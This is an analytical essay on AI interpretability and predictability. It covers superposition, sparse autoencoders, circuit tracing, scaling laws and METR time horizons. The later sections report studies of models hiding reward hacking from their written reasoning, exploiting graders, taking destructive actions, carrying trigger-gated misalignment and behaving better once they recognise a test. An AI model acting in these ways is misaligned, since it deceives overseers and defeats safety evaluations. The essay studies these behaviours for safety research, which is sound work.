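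In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Although they knew the task and had all the weights of this very small network, they could not at first say how it did the calculation. It might have memorised the answers in its training data, in which case it would have failed on any of the 12,769 possible sums missing from that data. After a long analysis they found that the network had learned, without being given the method, to turn each number into an angle, combine the angles with trigonometric identities, and read the answer off the result.

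That is an understanding of mechanism. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a similar standard for the whole field, that an explanation should trace causes through the real parts of the model and that a test should be able to refute it. Guest and colleagues use "understand" for something less demanding, so the dispute is partly over what the word means and partly over how far anyone can meet the higher standard in a model with billions of weights.

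### More concepts than neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to study. A neuron in a network adds up incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found neurons that responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels, and could follow some of the connections between them. Amodei writes that the car neuron responds to active wheel neurons below it.

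Language models were much harder to understand. When Anthropic's researchers began studying them in 2021, they could immediately make sense of a few neurons, but the vast majority responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Their explanation, called superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns.

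It is possible to do this with three concepts and only two neurons. Suppose the concepts are dogs, tax and snow, and the model gives them these patterns, which point in three directions 120 degrees apart:

dogs = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), snow = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the model tests for a concept by multiplying each of the two neurons' signals by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results. If the text is about tax, the signals are −0.5 and 0.87. The reading for tax is then (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1, and the reading for dogs is (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0), or −0.5.

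| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dogs reading | Tax reading | Snow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dogs and tax | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model treats negative readings as zero, it identifies any single concept perfectly. With two concepts present, the readings are weaker but still right. With all three, the signals cancel and the information is lost. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in most text. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to test this. The networks arranged their concepts this way on their own when the concepts were rare enough. When the concepts often occurred together, the networks kept only the most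 important ones and gave each its own direction.

Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to dogs, tax and snow, and could not tell what it represents. Real models have thousands of dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so these models have room for an enormous number of concepts.

### Separating the concepts

In about 2023, Anthropic and other groups found that a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, could undo some of this mixing. It is a second and simpler network. Researchers run the AI model on a great deal of text and record its internal signals at one layer. The autoencoder turns each set of signals into a much longer list of strengths, one for each candidate concept, and then tries to rebuild the signals from the list. Its training reduces

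error = (gap between real and rebuilt signals)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term penalizes using many concepts at once, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each moment with a few concepts out of many. Given the signals −0.5 and 0.87 from the table, a good autoencoder would list only tax. Researchers call each entry in the list a feature and work out its meaning from the texts in which it is strongest. They often have another AI model write the label.

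Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features. Many of these responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

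Amodei's count of over 30 million features found is generous, because about 65 per cent of the 34 million entries were dead, meaning that they never became active on a large sample of text. Roughly 12 million were in use. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the total is a billion, the researchers had found about 3 per cent of the concepts by his count, and about 1 per cent if dead entries are excluded. The billion is an estimate, but there is direct evidence that some features were missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

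A feature could tend to be active when a topic comes up without affecting what the model writes. Researchers test for this by steering, which means turning a feature up or down while the model runs and seeing what changes. When Anthropic greatly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the feature's label covers everything it does.

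The autoencoder also leaves a lot out. To measure how much, researchers replace the model's real signals with the rebuilt ones and check how well it still predicts the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the altered model usually does no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI reported a similar loss for GPT-4 that year, equivalent to roughly ten times less computing power. Bushnaq noted that this loss came from replacing signals in a single layer, and that following a calculation through the model would require replacing them in several.

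Google DeepMind then tested whether the features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages from a model's internal signals. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues there reported comparing autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much older tool that uses labelled examples to find the weighted sum of signals that best separates harmful messages from harmless ones. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages it had not been trained on. A detector built from one feature could not fit even the training examples. One built from about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of messages. The team decided to give research on autoencoders a lower priority.

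The test favoured the probe in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it might find something nobody had thought to look for. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, acknowledged this advantage in a fireside chat, *White-box Methods for AI Control*. He said sparse autoencoders were losing to "dumb baselines like linear probes", but they did very well at suggesting hypotheses about collections of social-science data, and the field should not abandon them.

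### From features to steps

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method meant to find the steps that connect the concepts inside a model. The researchers replace part of the model with a substitute that does approximately the same calculation using features. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and remove the weak links. The result is a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

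Amodei's example is a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas. The Texas feature and a feature for capitals together activate "Austin". The diagram suggests that the model takes two steps to reach the answer rather than recalling a memorised answer to the whole question. To check this, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the Texas features with those for California halfway through, and the model answered "Sacramento".

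The researchers also found signs of planning in the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words were already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Before this, it had been reasonable to think that a program trained to predict the next word would choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

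Such examples were chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the diagram covered only a small part of what the model was doing. A person needed several hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method also treats the model's attention, meaning which earlier words it draws information from, as given and does not explain it. Amodei expected researchers to find millions of circuits in a model, but at that time they had found only a small number, by hand.

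### What models write about their own reasoning

Models now usually write out a long passage of reasoning before they give an answer, and people can read it. But this text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model actually arrives at its answer.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that the last digit must be 5, and together these gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had learned to calculate and to explain calculation from different parts of its training, and nothing had forced the two to match.

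In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models trained to reason at length mention in their written reasoning the hints they use. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the suggested answer, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of their written explanations.

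This result may be weak evidence about tasks that require real working, because a model can use a hint like the professor's without writing anything down. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The models then wrote out their working almost every time. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for hard tasks than for easy ones, which helps with detecting dangerous plans, since most of them would be hard.

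But developers can easily spoil the evidence that a model's written reasoning provides. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote that it intended to. When they penalised the model for writing this, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning its intention. Researchers also disagree about what kind of process the written reasoning records, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

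Anthropic has since tried to read unwritten reasoning directly. In mid-2026 its researchers described a small, changing set of internal signals that correspond to unspoken words for the concepts a model is working with. The commentary *J-Space* (2026) was wary because so many earlier announcements had claimed that somebody could read a model's mind.

### Looking for faults

Developers want to understand a model's mechanism mainly so that they can find out what is wrong with it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in a model to test whether anyone could find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was to give higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it did not belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases.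 It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, without access to its weights or training data, and failed. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders and found features related to reward-model bias, which led them towards the fault. But they could also search the training documents, which described the biases in plain English, so it is hard to tell how much the autoencoders helped. The exercise shows that an audit can succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often audits will.

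A larger test was less encouraging for interpretability. For *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues prepared 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country, and would not disclose it when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the inside of the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it question the models from outside.

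By then, Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, where it could measure results. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had come to doubt that finding all of a model's mechanisms was the best use of their time, though they did not say that mechanisms were impossible to find.

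Anthropic has made interpretability a regular part of its system cards, the long test reports it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its most capable so far and a striking leap over the previous one. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that card, reports that the company automatically searched records of the model's training for moments when selected features were unusually strong, and found cases of manipulation and of getting round security measures. In one, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

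The card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports a similar finding. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A commentary on the card (Digital Applied, 2026) highlights coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk. About 24 per cent of training episodes contained internal signs that the model was treating the task as graded, and in 6 per cent it exploited this. Its written reasoning almost never mentioned this, so people who relied on that reasoning would have missed it.

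These findings are useful, but describing them with words like "aware" and "guilt" goes beyond what the method can establish. Researchers label a feature according to the texts in which it is active. A feature that is active in stories about guilt may also be active when a model does something that resembles a misdeed in such a story, whether or not anything like guilt is involved. The researchers have found an internal signal that distinguishes these episodes from ordinary ones, which may be enough for catching bad behaviour.

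In April 2025 Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That deadline is weeks away if it means the start of 2027, and at most about a year away if it means the end. The system cards show that interpretability detects some problems, including ones that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. They cannot show that it detects most problems, because nobody knows how many a real model has. Researchers can calculate the share detected only when they plant the faults themselves, and in the largest test of that kind interpretability was not the best tool available. On this evidence, Anthropic looks unlikely to meet the goal on time. It is too early to judge Amodei's longer forecast of a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

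### The dispute over neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay Cammarata published in October 2026, makes the most optimistic claim so far. It argues that most neurons make sense and that the field misread its own early evidence. Cammarata, who was once a pessimist, works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the original examples of superposition.

The best-known neuron with several meanings was one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) gives Cammarata's new explanation: the neuron detects a V shape they share. Other neurons acquired several meanings by association during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished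 neuron could easily mistake these meanings for a random mixture.

In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Strictly, the audit counts each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Cammarata says these shares depend on how weak a signal can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

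Newsroom America reports that specialists had mixed reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

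Hilton's and Cammarata's figures conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable function, while Hilton judges how much of the whole calculation anyone can explain. Someone can know what individual neurons do and still be unable to explain what they compute together.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks superposition occurs in the residual stream, a running total of signals that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons themselves, where the interference would cause too much noise. A neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, as the research note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. With two neurons and only two concepts, the model might represent the concepts as the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then respond to both concepts,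 even though the model has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

### Whether understanding is keeping up

Cammarata reports similar results in models of up to trillions of weights, which would mean that size is no great obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study, tested this in 23 open models. For each word, it switched off all but the most active neurons and measured how many had to stay on to keep the model's prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of this type, though only 1.4-fold in one.

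Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons through a calculation, even if each has a clear function, but people may not have to. Cammarata expects AI agents to run neuron experiments on a very large scale. If they can, the hours that Lindsey's team spent on each diagram will matter much less.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes explanations of a model that are meant for an algorithm rather than a person. The algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the model's average behaviour, such as how often it does something harmful, and the explanation could be as large and unreadable as the model itself. The researchers would test this approach against sampling, which means running the model many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Sampling is hard to beat for common behaviours, but a million runs will probably miss one that occurs once in a billion. An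 explanation that could reveal such a behaviour would be very valuable, though it would not help people understand the model.

In physics, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen fears a similar outcome, a "dystopia of future science" in which computers produce solutions that no physicist can follow. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) contrasts this with work by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had chess grandmasters learn ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving positions. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles and could partly explain the ideas behind the moves, though it is hard to judge how fully they understood them.

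For Amodei's purpose, the most informative measure would build on Bushnaq's. Researchers would replace as much of a model as they could with their explanation of it, test how well the result performed, and estimate how much computing it would take to train an ordinary model to perform as well. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train and the explained version performed like one that took 10²⁴, the explanation would have captured 10 per cent of the model. If a later model took 10²⁷ operations and its explained version performed like one that took 10²⁵, the explanation would have captured ten times as much in absolute terms but only 1 per cent of the model. The explanation would have to consist of parts that someone had labelled and tested, because otherwise a perfect copy of the weights would score 100 per cent.

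The published results do not yet form such a series, because they come from different models, methods and thresholds. They leave little doubt that understanding is growing in absolute terms, from a handful of neurons before 2020 to millions of features and some complete chains of reasoning. But it is probably falling behind the newest models. The best circuit diagrams describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. By 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was introducing Claude Fable 5.1, which was better at mathematical and scientific reasoning than models released a few months earlier. This trend could reverse quickly if Cammarata is right about neurons and agents can connect them. For now, premise 2 is true of mechanism in the sense that matters to Amodei, because developers can explain selected pieces of what a model does but cannot use those pieces to rule out a fault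 they have not thought of.

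## How far an AI model can be predicted from the outside

Climate scientists project the planet's average temperature without following each molecule of air. Developers might likewise be able to predict how a model will behave without being able to explain its mechanism. The best candidate for a comparable large-scale law concerns the loss, which is the error that training reduces. The loss falls smoothly as developers add weights and text, and formulas called scaling laws describe how fast it falls.

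### A law for the average error

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, most of them small, and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of words or word pieces in the training text. The first term, 1.69, is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and training text, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra error from limited text.

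The group then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion words or word pieces. For these values the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of about 14 per cent would have this loss, since −ln 0.144 is 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion words or word pieces, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it. The two models took roughly the same amount of computing to train, and Chinchilla did better on most tests, as its lower predicted loss suggested.

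*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected those numbers. It found that the published curve fitted the group's own data badly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366, which gives 1.97 for Chinchilla. The original paper's practical advice, to train on about 20 words or word pieces per weight, has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the model sizes implied by the original paper were inconsistent by up to 15.2 per cent, but that this hardly changed the advice. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the original fitting methods. Developers now often go far beyond 20 because a small model with a great deal of training is cheaper to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language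 Models* (2026) explains.

None of these corrections changes the general form of the law, and developers have used such laws to make predictions. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. Few climate projections have been as accurate over so large a range.

But unlike global temperature, a model's loss isn't something people worry about for its own sake. The loss is an average over every kind of text, so large changes in rare abilities can have little effect on it. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic raises the probability a model gives to these answers from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss on them falls by ln 9, or 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002. The losses predicted by the original and corrected formulas differ by more than a thousand times that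 amount. The law also covers only the first stage of training, before developers train the model by reward, and doesn't predict what the finished model will try to do.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got fewer than 10 per cent. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in 2022 and called the abilities emergent, meaning that large models had them, small ones didn't, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

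Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and gets credit only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each part right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent, which looks like a sudden jump. Schaeffer's group found that more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, and that some of the jumps disappeared with partial credit.

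This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters, because a program meant to break into a computer is of little use if only nine of its ten steps work.

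In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers and take remainders. The network memorised its training examples early on, did badly on new sums for a long time, and then abruptly got them right. When the researchers measured the trigonometric method inside it, they found that the method had been developing gradually all along. They could measure this only because they already knew what the method was. Most abilities may well have some measure that changes smoothly, but forecasters need to know beforehand what to measure.

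GPT-4's abilities were also only partly predictable. OpenAI correctly predicted how many problems the model would solve in part of a programming test. But on another task, which asks whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 got almost every question right.

### The length of tasks

METR's measurements of task length are closer to what a forecaster wants to know. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to how long each task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent's chance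 of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the slowest rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the fastest by 17. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025), so the forecast for a year later could be anywhere from 18 to 86 hours, depending on the period chosen.

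In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 to 40 hours as a likely range. By March, she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This result falls between Cotra's January and March expectations. A 40-hour week is at the top of her January range, but METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough.

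The trend has therefore been a fairly good guide, but the individual measurements are poor. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doublings may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

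The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the extrapolated task length was 33 times that in OpenAI's data for the same models and 41 times that in Google's. Success also varies greatly by type of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents at OpenAI complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI, none of which its staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI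 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Climate projections calculate the effects of a cause, emissions, whereas METR's trend only plots the length of tasks AI models can complete against the models' release dates. The trend could continue for years, but nobody can explain why the length keeps doubling well enough to predict when it will stop. A model that can complete longer tasks may also have either good or bad aims.

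### Bad code and bad character

The clearest failure to predict what a model will try to do came in early 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous suggestions to a user who was bored. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

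The phenomenon is called emergent misalignment. Betley's group found it by accident, and the experts they surveyed before publishing did not expect it. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it, so the harm must have come from what the exchange implied about whether the assistant was cheating the user or helping.

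The group also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when the request contained a particular marker. This model gave misaligned answers to other questions only when those questions contained the marker, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have passed the model.

One explanation came from Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after it was trained on the bad code. They found a feature that was most active on text about morally dubious characters. Increasing the feature's activity made a normal model misaligned, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model learned about different kinds of people from its original training text, and training on bad code makes it act more like the kind of person who would write such code. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour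 was enough to reverse the misalignment.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues asked why the model does not learn only to write bad code. They could train a model to be bad in just one subject, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Being bad in general got the same results with smaller changes to the weights, so training tends to find that solution first.

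*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the new training wearing away the developer's safety training, rather than to a villainous character taking over. That may be part of the explanation, but Betley's group later found the same effect in models that had never had safety training.

These explanations, like those of 2023's heat, came after the fact, but they have since had some predictive use. If the model draws conclusions from what its behaviour implies, telling it during training that the user wants the bad behaviour should limit the damage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on this technique, called inoculation prompting, and concludes that it partly works.

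### Learning to please the grader

Højmark's group, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, was interested in a tendency that ordinary training by reward might produce without any bad examples. A model trained this way could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what its grader, the program that scores its answers, rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

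To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership liked, and never how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is then

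grader-following = rate of an action when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions also sided with the grader more across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The documents in those tests concerned harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

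The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership, and it correctly identified which one each model was trying to please. The figures do not describe the o3 that the public used, which had safety training, and the beliefs were artificial. But the experiment does show that the tendency can grow during training that nobody designed to produce it.

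One way to predict how a model will turn out before training ends is to extrapolate from the early part of the run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found, in eight models, that the most important changes to the weights during reinforcement learning follow nearly a straight line. By extending the line from early in training, the researchers could skip ahead and still keep over 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. They predicted how well a model would reason but did not predict its goals.

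A more ambitious approach is to work out from theory which aims training will favour. *Physics of RL* tries this with a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. It hypothesises that an AI model is more likely to end up seeking reward the more varied its training tasks are.

A simple count shows why this is plausible. Suppose a training run allows 1,000 rewarded attempts. With 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can earn about 100 rewards, and with 100 kinds it can earn only about 10. Working out what the grader rewards can earn all 1,000 in both cases. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to win, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

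If this theory is right, it is awkward for developers, because adding variety is also the usual way to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson. Højmark's results fit the theory's general picture but do not test it, because the o3 versions all come from one training run and so cannot show whether more variety would have strengthened the tendency. A proper test would use the theory to predict a number for how strongly a model will follow its grader, then train the model and compare the result. Climate science had a comparable test in Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 calculation, which others could check against decades of later warming.

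### Models that recognise a test

Predicting an AI model's behaviour from the outside requires accurate observations, but a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because air doesn't warm or cool in response to being measured.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real conversations by showing them records of both and asking whether each was a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test, unprompted, in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit.

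The o3 versions in Højmark's study reasoned in writing about their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of the transcripts from tests designed to bring this out. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal signals found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader. These rates come from different situations, so they do not form a trend, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests.

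A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In other experiments it cites, the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect when reasoning models say that they are being tested. It also cites another group, which found that a model's ability to spot a test varies independently of whether it acts on that knowledge.

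Where a model does behave better in tests, the arithmetic is simple. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × real rate

Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time, but recognises 10 per cent of the tests and behaves well on those. Its measured rate is 1.8 per cent. If its successor misbehaves 4 per cent of the time but recognises 70 per cent of the tests, its measured rate is 1.2 per cent. The developer would report that the new model is safer, when it misbehaves twice as often. More tests would not help, because they would all share the same bias.

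Earlier machines have also behaved differently when tested. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Investigators could catch this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A developer can also watch a model in real use, but only after releasing it, and rare faults may take a long time to show up.

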